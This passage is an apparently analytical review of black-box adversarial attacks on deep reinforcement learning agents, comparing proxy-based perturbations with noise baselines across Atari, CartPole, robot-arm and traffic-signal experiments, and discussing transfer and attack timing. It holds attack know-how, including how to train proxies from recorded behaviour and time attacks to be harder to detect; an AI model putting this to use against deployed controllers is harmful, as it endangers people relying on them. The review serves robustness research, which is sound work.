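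The ranking of the proxies is evidence that the perturbations are more than noise. At a given ε and norm, perturbations from different proxies have about the same size. If only size mattered, all the proxies would lower the score equally, apart from chance. The action proxy did more damage than the value proxy, so the pattern of the perturbation matters too. This argument doesn't require a noise baseline, but it applies only to the better proxies, because the next-state proxy could rank last and do no more damage than noise.

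Ten episodes is also a small sample: the standard error of a ten-episode average is 0.32 times the standard deviation of single-episode scores. A ranking that recurs across games, victims and norms is more reliable than a gap at any single point, so the safest finding is that the action proxy performed strongly in every game.

### Why more steps did not help

Inkawhich and colleagues expected the momentum iterative method to do more damage than the one-step method, but it didn't. They suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy. Each extra step follows the proxy's loss further from the unaltered frame, sometimes to points where the victim's loss behaves differently.

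A small example shows how this can happen even when the proxy and the victim have identical gradients at the start. Let the input be two numbers that both start at zero, and let the L2 budget be ε = 0.1. The victim's loss is x₁ + 0.1x₂. The proxy's loss is

x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 20x₂²,

so the proxy is sensitive to large changes in x₂ in a way that the victim isn't. At the starting point, both gradients are (1, 0.1). The one-step attack moves to about (0.0995, 0.0100), and both losses rise by about 0.10.

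An iterative attack that maximizes the proxy's loss within the budget ends at about (0.024, 0.097). It raises the proxy's loss by 0.22, more than twice as much as the single step did, but it raises the victim's loss by only 0.034, a third as much as the single step did. The attacker sees only the proxy's loss and would conclude that the extra steps had helped.

Inkawhich and colleagues point to the difference between the proxies' loss and the victim's as a possible explanation for the proxies' results. That difference can't explain why the surrogate agent also gained nothing from extra steps, because the surrogate trains on the same kind of loss as the victim. For the surrogate, they suggest that reinforcement learning itself makes the models diverge. Each agent generates its own training data by playing, so two agents that learn by the same method still see different data and can form different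 decision boundaries. They did not test either explanation. It is a little surprising that momentum didn't help, because it is partly meant to reduce this kind of overfitting.

Their result does not mean that an attacker without access to the victim should always take a single step. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested an agent with continuous actions and found that the one-step method became much weaker when the gradients came from a substitute policy. The drop was worst on the simulated control tasks Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker, and these researchers also attributed it to overfitting. A method based on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which refines each perturbation over many steps, was more stable. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine how well an attack transfers.

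### An experiment in which noise did almost as well

Later in 2019, a second group published results that challenge the whole approach. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) attacked trained agents using recordings of the agents' states and actions, which this report calls an SA attacker.

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes and trained a sequence-to-sequence model, a kind of network common in machine translation, to predict either the victim's next action or its next ten. The model has separate branches for the recent states, the recent actions and the current state, and combines them to make its prediction. They chose the length of the history by training briefly with lengths of up to 50 steps and keeping the most accurate. They trained on 90% of the recorded data and tested on the rest.

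| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

CartPole is a simple balancing task in which the agent observes only four numbers. The CartPole victims were trained with DQN, A2C (a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together) or Rainbow (an extended version of DQN). The published score curves for Pong and Space Invaders are for DQN victims.

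Zhao and colleagues then used the model's gradients to attack the victims with the one-step method and with projected gradient descent, an iterative method. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

On CartPole, the computed perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise did. But across the three games, they lowered the score only slightly more than noise, if at all, and the one-step and iterative methods performed similarly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that random noise should be the baseline for any work of this kind, and that earlier studies were deficient because they lacked it.

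Two years earlier, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with an attack that used the agent's own gradient, on a Pong agent trained with A3C, a close relative of A2C. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect and noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage, but the one-step gradient attack worked at ε = 0.001. A perturbation computed from the gradient can therefore beat noise by a wide margin on an Atari agent. If Zhao and colleagues' attack hardly beat noise, the likely explanation is poor transfer from the substitute to the victim, or the fragility of the victims they chose.

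### Whether the experiments conflict

Inkawhich and colleagues report strong attacks, while Zhao and colleagues report attacks that are hardly worth computing. However, their experiments differ in almost every way that could affect how well an attack works.

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | DQN and PPO, trained with noise | DQN, A2C and Rainbow; no noise training reported |
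| Games | Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest | CartPole, Pong, Space Invaders |
| Substitute's input | Current state | Current state, past states, past actions |
| What the attacker alters | The state, a stack of four frames | The newest frame only |
| Norm | L∞ and L2 | L2 on the score curves |
| Noise | Uniform, in a separate test | Gaussian, on the same curves as the attacks |
| Runs per point | 10 | 20 |

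The most important difference between the experiments is probably how the victims were trained. Plain agents failed under noise in both. Inkawhich and colleagues treated this as a defect and hardened their agents before measuring the attacks, while Zhao and colleagues measured the attacks on plain agents. When noise alone can ruin an agent, a better perturbation can't lower its score much further. So the finding that noise does nearly as well as the attacks on plain agents is compatible with the finding that proxies work on hardened ones.

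The Pong attacks had similar budgets, so a difference in budget does not explain the results. Zhao and colleagues found that an L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail. Spread evenly over one frame of 84 by 84 pixels, this is 0.8/84 ≈ 0.0095 per pixel, or about 2.4 grey levels out of 255. The norm of 2.4 in Inkawhich and colleagues' Pong illustration covers four frames, or 1.2 per frame if each gets an equal share. Space Invaders needed a norm of at least 4.0, or about 12 grey levels per pixel, so a budget that makes an agent fail in one game can be too small in another.

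The size of the noise effect in Pong is itself informative. Suppose the victim's loss were linear near the current frame. Noise of length ε would then typically change the loss by about

ε · ‖g‖₂ / √n,

where g is the victim's own gradient, and would be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attack through a substitute with cosine R would raise the loss by ε · R · ‖g‖₂, which is R√n times as much. For one Atari frame, √n is 84, so even a poor substitute with R = 0.1 should have about eight times the effect of noise. In CartPole, √n is only 2, and noise has at least half the effect of the best possible attack.

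Noise nearly matching an attack is therefore not very surprising in CartPole, but it is in Pong, where there are at least two possible explanations. Noise may do its damage by making the frame unlike anything the agent saw in training, rather than through the linear effect. Inkawhich and colleagues suspected this of their own plain agents, and hardening would remove this source of damage. Alternatively, the substitute's gradients may have had almost nothing in common with the victim's, in which case hardening would not help the attacker at all.

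The second possibility is plausible despite the 97% accuracy in Pong. The sequence model receives the victim's past actions, and a Pong agent often has reason to keep moving its paddle the same way for several steps. The model can therefore score well by continuing the recent pattern and relying little on the new frame. But the attacker can alter only that frame, so it can use only the gradient with respect to it. The action proxy in the snooping experiments receives only the current state, so it has to predict the action from the pixels. Zhao and colleagues did not check how much their model depends on the new frame, so this explanation remains a guess.

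An attack that changes more actions than noise does may not cost the victim more points, because many steps in a game don't matter. A Pong agent, for example, can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is travelling towards the opponent and lose nothing. The design of the experiment also narrows the differences in score, because the attack cannot begin until the model has enough history. In CartPole the model uses 50 past steps, during which the victim collects reward. Zhao and colleagues note that for this reason even a powerful attack cannot bring the score to zero. They also report that results vary widely between runs, depending on the situation when the attack starts.

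The results neither contradict nor confirm each other, because Zhao and colleagues never attacked a noise-hardened agent, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not publish attack and noise curves for the same victim at equal L2 norms. Where noise already works against a plain agent, an attacker doesn't need to eavesdrop, since adding noise requires only the ability to alter the input.

### Later comparisons with noise

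Fan and colleagues come closest to connecting these experiments, because they attacked both plain and noise-trained victims and also tested noise, including random-sign noise. Their attacker has an advantage over a snooping attacker because it trains in a matching environment. They measure the number of steps in an episode on which a simulated vehicle or drone breaks a safety rule, rather than the score.

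Across five simulations with three budgets each, the attack caused more violations than any random baseline in 12 of 15 cases. The exceptions all had small or medium budgets (ε = 0.05 in the driving task CarRun, and ε = 0.05 and 0.10 in the flying task DroneRun). So noise can beat a computed attack when the attack's models are poor or the budget is small.

In CarCircle, where a car must circle without crossing a boundary, noise at ε = 0.10 caused about 48 violations per 300-step episode in the plain victim, and the attack caused 97. When Fan and colleagues attacked a victim trained with uniform noise, the attack still caused 72 violations, while noise caused at most 15. Noise training thus removed most of the damage from noise but little of the damage from the attack. This pattern would reconcile the 2019 papers.

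Training a victim on noise may not always make it harder to attack. Kos and Song found that retraining on noise gave their Pong agent some resistance to the one-step attack, which would make a successful attack on a hardened victim more impressive. In DroneRun, the opposite happened: the attack caused 66 violations in the plain victim and 259 in the noise-trained one. Each configuration had only one trained victim, so the difference may come from that particular agent. Still, noise training can change how an agent responds to attacks as well as to noise, so results on hardened victims can't be assumed to hold for plain ones.

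Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot, altering the encoded sensor readings that its controller receives. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of 5 runs under uniform noise with the same ε.

A traffic-light experiment is closer to snooping, and its result is less favorable to the attacker. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a PPO controller in a simulation of a junction in Cologne. The controller receives reports of the queue in each lane and chooses which directions get a green light. The attacker records the reports from its own approach road and the signals the controller displays, and trains an action proxy that predicts the signal correctly 79% of the time. It then adds invented vehicles to the reports for the two lanes on its own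 road. Saleh and colleagues compared this attack with adding random numbers of vehicles and with always reporting the longest queue the budget allows, which requires no recording.

| Attack | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Action proxy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

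The action proxy clearly beats noise but causes no more delay than the simple rule could. The attacker can only add vehicles, and only in two lanes, so it knows the harmful direction before it records anything. Random numbers do worse because they leave part of the budget unused, much as uniform noise does under L∞. The proxy does let the attacker choose between causing general delay and getting more green time for its own road, and it also alters fewer reports.

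An Atari attacker has thousands of pixels to change and no such obvious direction to change them in. But a fixed change, such as brightening the whole frame by ε or reusing a perturbation computed for another frame, might still do more harm than random noise. The proxy attacks should therefore be compared with fixed changes too, because an attacker who can do as much damage with a fixed change doesn't need the proxies. The reported results of the two 2019 experiments include no such comparison.

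### A decisive comparison

The experiment that would settle the matter for Atari is not complicated. It would take plain and noise-hardened versions of the same agents and attack both through the same proxies. On the same curves it would plot Gaussian noise for the L2 attacks, random-sign noise for the L∞ attacks and a few fixed changes to the frame. (Andam and colleagues, who study teams of agents, test several kinds of noise for this reason.)

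Another control would destroy the computed perturbation's direction, for example by flipping the sign of each pixel's change at random. The size of every change stays the same, so any advantage the original has over this version must come from its signs. Fan and colleagues ran a related test, using the victim's own gradient, in which they trained the model that defines their attack's goal on shuffled labels. At ε = 0.10 in CarCircle, the attack caused 101 violations with the real goal and 53 with the scrambled one, while uniform noise caused 39, so the scrambled attack was a stricter baseline than noise in this test.

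Besides the score, the comparison should include how often the victim's action changes and how closely the proxy's gradients align with the victim's. If the attack changes many actions but lowers the score by only a few points, it is changing the wrong actions. The proxy has failed if the attack changes no more actions than random noise does.

It would also need many more episodes than either 2019 experiment used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two average scores, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

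16 · (σ/d)²

episodes per condition, where σ is the spread of single-episode scores. With 10 episodes, the difference has to be about 1.3σ, and with 20 it has to be about 0.9σ. To detect an advantage over noise of a quarter of σ would take about 256 episodes. And since agents trained in the same way can differ in how fragile they are, the experimenter would have to repeat all this on several independently trained victims.

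## What happens when the proxy learns by a different method from the victim?

A proxy can have a different training objective or network architecture from its victim, or it can have learned from a different agent's behaviour. The last happens, for example, if the operator retrains the victim after the attacker has finished recording, because the proxy then imitates an agent that is no longer in use.

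Inkawhich and colleagues varied the objective and the architecture, but in every test they report, they trained the proxy on recordings of the same agent they attacked.

The surrogate agent has the victim's objective and architecture but is trained without observing the victim. The action proxy is trained on the victim's decisions, with a different objective and a smaller network. Attacks using either one did about equal damage, against both DQN and PPO victims, so imitating the victim's decisions seems to help an attacker about as much as copying its objective and architecture.

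The value proxy isolates the effect of the training objective better than the next-state proxy does. It has the same network as the action proxy except for the final layer, so its attacks are probably weaker because of the task it learned, including how hard that task is. The next-state proxy also differs in architecture, so its results can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

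There is little evidence on the effect of architecture alone. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) computed a fixed perturbation on one reinforcement learning agent that detects network intrusions, and the perturbation also worked on agents with other architectures. But the attacker had the first agent's parameters, and the inputs were traffic records, not images.

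### Agents trained with different algorithms

In the easiest case, there is almost no mismatch between the proxy and the victim. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) trained a second DQN with a similar architecture on the same stored experience as the first, and perturbations computed on one also affected the other.

Huang and colleagues then gave the first evidence of transfer between reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting points and kept up to three of the best. They tested every pairing of source and victim over ten episodes.

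All these agents had the same architecture and differed in their training algorithm, but the algorithm also affects which states an agent visits while learning, and therefore its training data. A snooping proxy partly avoids this problem because it learns from the victim's own play.

Attacks transferred less well across algorithms than within one algorithm, as the opening section reported, but attacks under the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes, were an exception. Huang and colleagues found that, for most games and algorithms, an L1 attack computed on an agent trained by a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as one computed on the victim itself. The best L1 attack puts all of the allowed change into the few pixels with the most influence. With ε = 0.001, the changes can total 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

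One of their Pong examples suggests why. The perturbation in effect adds a fake ball slightly below the real one, which could mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball. Inkawhich and colleagues tested only L∞ and L2 attacks, so it is unknown whether a snooping proxy could produce perturbations like this.

Huang and colleagues' results show that an attack can survive a change of algorithm, but their attacker could train in the victim's environment.

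Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction between two algorithms than in the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) tested policies for simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. Of the adversarial states found for the PPO policy, 98% also worked on the A2C policy, but only 13% of those found for A2C worked on PPO. Similarity between the policies can't explain this difference alone, and the A2C policy may have been fragile. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that attacks made for A2C had to alter the input more often to work on other algorithms. A transfer rate therefore depends on the particular victim as well as on the mismatch between algorithms.

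### A Q-learning copy of three victims

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, came closer to snooping. Their victims were CartPole agents trained with DQN, A2C or PPO2 (an implementation of PPO). They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of each victim's states, actions and rewards, and trained a copy on each recording. The copy always learned action values, even when the victim had learned a policy directly.

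Their training method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, combines the usual DQN loss with a term for matching the recorded action a_E (and with two further terms, for returns over ten steps and for keeping the weights small):

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

The margin l is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim moved left, and the copy assigns a value of 1.0 to left and 0.5 to right. The term is then max(1.0, 0.5 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.3. It falls to zero only when the value of left exceeds that of right by at least 0.8.

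After 5,000 training steps on the recording, the copy then learns by playing CartPole itself. The published training curves cover 100,000 steps, 20 times the size of the largest recording. The attacker therefore needs its own CartPole environment, which a snooping attacker doesn't have.

To test transfer, Behzadan and Hsu computed a one-step perturbation with ε = 0.01 for each state. If it changed the copy's action, they gave the altered state to the victim and counted a success if the victim's action changed too. The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode, over 100 episodes.

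| Victim | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.30 | 78.19 | 175.11 |
| A2C | 21.58 | 151.47 | 156.44 |
| PPO2 | 74.71 | 112.96 | 173.94 |

With 5,000 observations, the attack changed the victim's action on about a third of the steps, whichever algorithm had trained the victim. There is no sign that the attack worked better when the proxy and victim learned by methods from the same family. The DQN victim was the only one that shared a family with the proxy, yet it was the hardest to attack with 2,500 observations and by far the hardest with 1,000.

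This reversal may be due to chance. Behzadan and Hsu give no error bars, and each cell comes from one copy. Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the noise from individual games but not the differences between training runs, so a single badly trained copy could explain the 3.30.

The count also depends on how easily the copy is fooled, because a perturbation has to fool the copy before it reaches the victim. A low count could mean that the copy was hard to fool, rather than that its perturbations transferred badly. The share of perturbations that transferred would distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the totals. It also counts changed actions instead of lost points and includes no noise baseline, which matters in CartPole because noise is also effective there.

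Behzadan and Hsu also used the copies in a second attack. They trained an adversary to decide when to push the victim into the action the copy valued least, and assumed that every push succeeded. With 6 to 11 pushes, the victims lost an average of 478 to 491 points per episode out of a possible 500.

Here the size of the recording hardly mattered. The DQN victim lost 486 points with the copy from 1,000 observations and 491 with the copy from 5,000. So the copy that produced almost no transferable perturbations could still be used to choose which action to force and when. CartPole is an easy test because it has only two actions, but the result suggests that a proxy can predict the victim's behaviour well enough to plan an attack even when perturbations computed from its gradients don't transfer.

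### Policies cloned from demonstrations

Training an action proxy is a form of behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of a policy from recorded states and actions. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks transferred between policies trained by five cloning methods on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can into a bin (Can) or fit a square nut onto a rod (Square).

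Their training objectives differ widely:

- Vanilla BC minimises the squared error in the predicted action.
- LSTM-GMM has a memory of past frames and predicts a mixture of likely actions.
- IBC (implicit behaviour cloning) learns a score for every possible action and searches for the best one.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of actions.
- VQ-BET predicts codes that stand for short stretches of movement.

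All five use the same type of image encoder, however, so their architectures match in the part that processes the pixels.

The attack adds one fixed perturbation to every camera image, with ε = 0.0625, or 16 grey levels. Kalra and colleagues report that, among victims that succeeded at least half the time without an attack, attacks computed on one method cut the success of another by up to 88% in Lift, 99% in Can and 100% in Square.

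The attacker had no access to the victim, but it had all the parameters of another policy for the same task and the expert demonstrations it used to fit the perturbation. Both policies were built for the same benchmark, so they probably learned from the same or similar demonstrations. An SA attacker could in principle replace these resources with recordings of the victim, since behaviour cloning requires no environment, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this.

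The table shows the victims' success rates in Can and Square. It leaves out IBC, which almost never completed these tasks even without an attack. "Same method" means the attack came from an independently trained policy that learned by the victim's method.

| Task | Victim | Random noise | Attack from same method | Strongest attack from another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Vanilla BC | 72% | 2% | 1% |
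| Can | LSTM-GMM | 83% | 48% | 11% |
| Can | Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 31% |
| Can | VQ-BET | 93% | 30% | 50% |
| Square | Vanilla BC | 64% | 7% | 4% |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | Diffusion Policy | 96% | 12% | 87% |
| Square | VQ-BET | 68% | 10% | 22% |

In these tasks, the best attacks built on a proxy that learned by another method usually did far more damage than noise. The 88% drop in Lift is less impressive because it comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success fell from 95% to 11% under attack but also to 41% under noise. Such attacks barely affected the remaining victims in Lift.

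How much the method mattered depended on the victim. In Square, Diffusion Policy resisted every attack computed on another method but almost always failed under an attack computed on another Diffusion Policy. Vanilla BC failed under both kinds of attack. Perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy were also the strongest against most other victims, so transfer was again stronger in one direction than the other. The last column makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice, because it shows the best source chosen after the fact, and an attacker who can't test perturbations on the victim doesn't know which source to use.

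### Can an attacker find out the victim's algorithm?

If matching the victim's method sometimes helps, an attacker would want to know that method. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to infer it from the victim's actions.

They considered five algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C, and two relatives of A2C called ACER and ACKTR. For each algorithm, they trained 50 agents in the victim's environment and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, for a total of 12,500 sequences. They labelled each sequence with the algorithm used to train the agent. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions.

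In CartPole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, where guessing would give 20%. It recognised PPO best (99%) and ACER worst (54%). Accuracy was higher in Pong, where the classifier identified every DQN sequence. Chen and colleagues think DQN stands out because it is the only one of the five algorithms that relies on action values alone.

These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from the same agent could land in both, and the classifier could score well by recognising individual agents. In a harder test, they ran the classifier on CartPole agents trained with different settings. The classifier was right about 78% to 80% of the time when they changed the learning rate or training length, and 72% when they added a layer to the agents' networks.

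Chen and colleagues let the attacker run the victim to collect the 200 actions, but a pure eavesdropper with SA or SRA access could collect them by waiting. The eavesdropper could not build the classifier, though, because that requires training 250 agents in the victim's environment. A classifier from another game would be hard to reuse, since the actions and the rhythm of play differ.

Knowing which algorithm trained the victim would also be of limited use to an eavesdropper, because an action proxy learns from recorded pairs by supervised learning whatever that algorithm was. Chen and colleagues need this information to choose the algorithm for their copy, which learns by acting in the environment while a second network is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the victim's.

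Their evidence that attacks are stronger when the proxy and victim use the same algorithm is also ambiguous. In Pong, with one-step perturbations at ε = 0.15, attacks succeeded more often when the source agent belonged to the victim's algorithm family. But that source was a copy of the victim, while the agents from other families were trained from scratch, so the advantage may come from the copying.

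The paper's measurements make this plausible. A PPO copy's action probabilities were very close to the victim's on 97% of states, but an agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm often behaved quite differently. To separate the effects, the experiments would also need to include attacks on the victim through a same-family agent trained from scratch and through a copy from another family.

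The attacker does not always need a close copy of the victim, either. In the traffic-light experiment from the previous section, Saleh and colleagues also trained a proxy on the full traffic report. It predicted the controller's signal with 99% accuracy, compared with 79% for the proxy that saw only the attacker's own road, but attacks using the two proxies were about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the attacker needs the right direction of change rather than a faithful copy, though in this attack the harmful direction was obvious from the start.

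### Recordings of a different agent

Fan and colleagues trained the attack on demonstrations by one safe policy and used it against another, independently trained policy for the same task. They tested 11 such pairings at three budgets each. The attack caused a median of 1.03 times as many safety violations as one built from the victim's own demonstrations, so using another agent's demonstrations usually did not weaken it.

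In the driving task CarRun, the attack failed when built from the victims' own demonstrations, which contained almost no violations. When built from another agent's recordings, it raised the number of violations per episode from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0 to 129.8 for the other.

The attack also worked across training procedures. Attacks based on demonstrations by ordinary agents beat random noise in 40 of 54 cases against victims hardened in various ways. One pairing in the flying task DroneRun failed in one direction. Fan and colleagues did not test transfer between tasks.

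Their attacker uses the demonstrations mainly to learn what safe behaviour looks like and how the vehicle moves, and it learns its substitute policy through practice. It never tries to reproduce the victim's individual decisions, so using recordings from another agent does little harm to its performance. An action proxy does learn those decisions, including quirks that other agents don't share, so using another agent's recordings may harm its performance more.

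The surrogate agent's success gives some reason to think that the loss would be tolerable. If two agents trained separately on the same game have similar weaknesses, a proxy trained on one may work on the other. But the perturbation would then have to transfer from the proxy to the recorded agent's weaknesses and from there to the new victim, and some of its effect could be lost each time. (Zhao and colleagues also report a transfer test across DQN, A2C and Rainbow agents, though only in CartPole.)

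### Directions shared between games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, attacked agents with perturbations computed in a different Atari game. The agents were trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to avoid overestimating action values. Korkmaz picked a random state from one game, used that game's agent to compute a small change to the state that altered the agent's action, and added the same change to every state of another game.

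Korkmaz set the L2 budget low enough that Gaussian noise of the same size had little effect. The table gives the damage on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent scored as low as if it had chosen the worst action at every step. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, the elastic-net attack favours perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels.

| Victim's game | Elastic-net, from another game | Carlini–Wagner, from another game | Gaussian noise |
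|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The perturbations also worked on agents trained to resist attacks. A perturbation from an ordinary CrazyClimber agent caused damage of 0.66 to such an agent in Pong and 0.55 to one in RoadRunner, compared with about 0.02 for noise.

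Korkmaz concludes that agents trained in different Atari games rely on similar fragile features. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the result as a sign of an approximately linear structure in what the agents learn. The changes in the victims' actions give this some support. In JamesBond, a single fixed perturbation pushed the agent towards the same action in many states. It did more damage than perturbations computed separately for each state (0.61 compared with 0.10), because repeating one action stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles.

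The attacks may also transfer because sparse perturbations leave a few strong marks that agents mistake for objects. In four of the six games, the elastic-net perturbations transferred much better than the Carlini–Wagner ones, although they had the same L2 norm. This explanation would also fit the success of Huang and colleagues' L1 attacks across algorithms. Gaussian noise is spread over the whole image, so random sparse marks with the same L1 and L2 norms as the attack would be a fairer baseline. If they did as much damage, the attacks could transfer without the agents sharing any learned direction.

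Either way, the result matters for snooping because an attacker could train its own agent in a public game and so have the same full access that Korkmaz had to the agent that supplied the perturbation. The attacker would not need the victim's environment or any recordings, provided that the two games used the same input format. Proxy attacks should therefore be compared with a perturbation from another game, along with other fixed changes.

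## Can an eavesdropper choose when to attack?

In the attacks described so far, Inkawhich and colleagues altered every frame. An attacker that altered only a few would be harder to detect, and it might do nearly as much damage because many steps in a game don't matter. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) give an example from Pong in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A small perturbation at step 84 of one game makes the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, but a perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does no harm.

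An attacker can't find the best steps to attack by trying every combination. It can alter each frame or leave it alone, so an episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ plans, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Altering one frame can also change every later state. Lin and colleagues therefore use a simple rule.

### Timing by the victim's preferences

The rule measures how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

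c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

The attacker alters the frame only if c(s) is at least a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer attacks. A wrong action is likely to do more harm when the victim strongly prefers one action than when it gives all actions nearly equal probabilities. For a DQN victim, Lin and colleagues first convert the action values to probabilities with a softmax.

They tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games, using perturbations that pushed the victim towards its least-preferred action. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* criticises such timing rules as heuristics without a theoretical basis.

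Lin and colleagues' attacker reads the preferences directly from the victim's network, which a snooping attacker can't do. An action proxy also outputs a probability for each action, but these probabilities show how predictable the victim is, not how much depends on its choice. A DQN victim always plays its top action, so a perfect action proxy would give that action a probability of 1 in every state, and c would always be 1, whether the ball was near or far.

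### The snooping version

Inkawhich and colleagues instead estimate what each action would lead to. They add an action-conditioned next-state proxy, which predicts the next frame from the current state and a chosen action. For each new frame, the attacker does the following:

1. It predicts the next state for every action the victim could take.
2. It scores each predicted state with the value proxy.
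3. It applies a softmax to the scores, so that a score vᵢ becomes exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ).
4. It subtracts the smallest result from the largest to get c, and alters the frame if c is at least β.

With three actions and β = 0.3, two cases might look like this:

| Scores | After the softmax | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.70, 0.16, 0.14 | 0.56 | Attack |
| 1.0, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.03 | Wait |

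Only an SRA attacker, who sees states, rewards and actions, can use this method, because it requires both a next-state proxy, trained on states and actions, and a value proxy, trained on states and rewards. Any of the attacker's proxies can produce the perturbation itself.

Because of the softmax, the decision to attack depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores in the first case are divided by 5, c falls to 0.11 and the attacker waits. Standardising the returns therefore affects the timing of attacks, although it made no difference to the perturbations. The attacker can allow for this by computing c on its recordings and setting β so that, for example, c exceeds it in only a quarter of the recorded states.

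The rule also excludes some states where a mistake would be disastrous. If five of six actions are equally good and the sixth loses the game, the softmax gives each good action at most 0.2, so c can't reach 0.3. Skipping such states suits the one-step attack that Inkawhich and colleagues use, because that attack only pushes the victim away from its top action and would probably leave it with another good one. But an attack that aims for the worst action, like Lin and colleagues', would miss a chance to make the victim lose.

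### Better than random timing, worse than a surrogate

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the method on noise-hardened DQN and PPO agents over 30,000 time steps, using one-step perturbations from the action proxy. It did markedly better than altering frames at random times with the same proxy's gradients, but worse than applying Lin and colleagues' rule to a surrogate agent.

The surrogate supplied both the gradients and the timing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But when the attacker altered every frame, the action proxy's perturbations did about as much damage as the surrogate's, so worse timing probably explains much of the gap.

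The comparison with random timing is fairer, though it may still overstate the method's advantage. In Pong, the steps that matter come in runs as the ball approaches. An agent can correct one wrong move on the next step, but several in a row may leave the paddle too far from the ball. A rule that attacks in bursts could therefore beat scattered attacks even if it timed the bursts badly. Random bursts of the same lengths would be a stricter control.

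Inkawhich and colleagues think noisy value estimates are the main bottleneck. Only errors that differ between actions matter, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose three actions are equally good, and the value proxy's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. On average, the highest and lowest scores will then be about 1.0 apart. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give c = 0.32, so the attacker would often alter a frame when the choice of action didn't matter. The real differences in value between actions can also be small, since one action may move the paddle by only a few pixels.

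### Actions the victim never took

More recordings of the same victim would reduce some of this noise, but might not show what happens when the victim makes a mistake. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that an agent learns this by trial and error during training, but a proxy that has observed only one trained policy can't.

Suppose a Pong agent always moves up when the ball is heading for the top corner. The recordings never show it moving down there, but the next-state proxy can probably predict how the paddle would move from other parts of the game. It is harder for the value proxy to predict that the resulting position is dangerous, because the recordings may contain no similar position that led to a lost point, especially if the victim plays well and makes few mistakes. If the value proxy gives that position the usual high value, c stays low and the attacker waits when an attack would work.

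With perfect proxies, the method would be nearly right. But it ignores the immediate reward for each action, so it can miss an action that scores immediately. It also assumes the victim will play normally afterwards, so it underestimates the damage from attacking several steps in a row.

Zhao and colleagues raise a related difficulty for attacks that aim for a particular action. If the attacker has never seen the victim take its less-preferred actions, it probably can't tell which of them would do the most harm.

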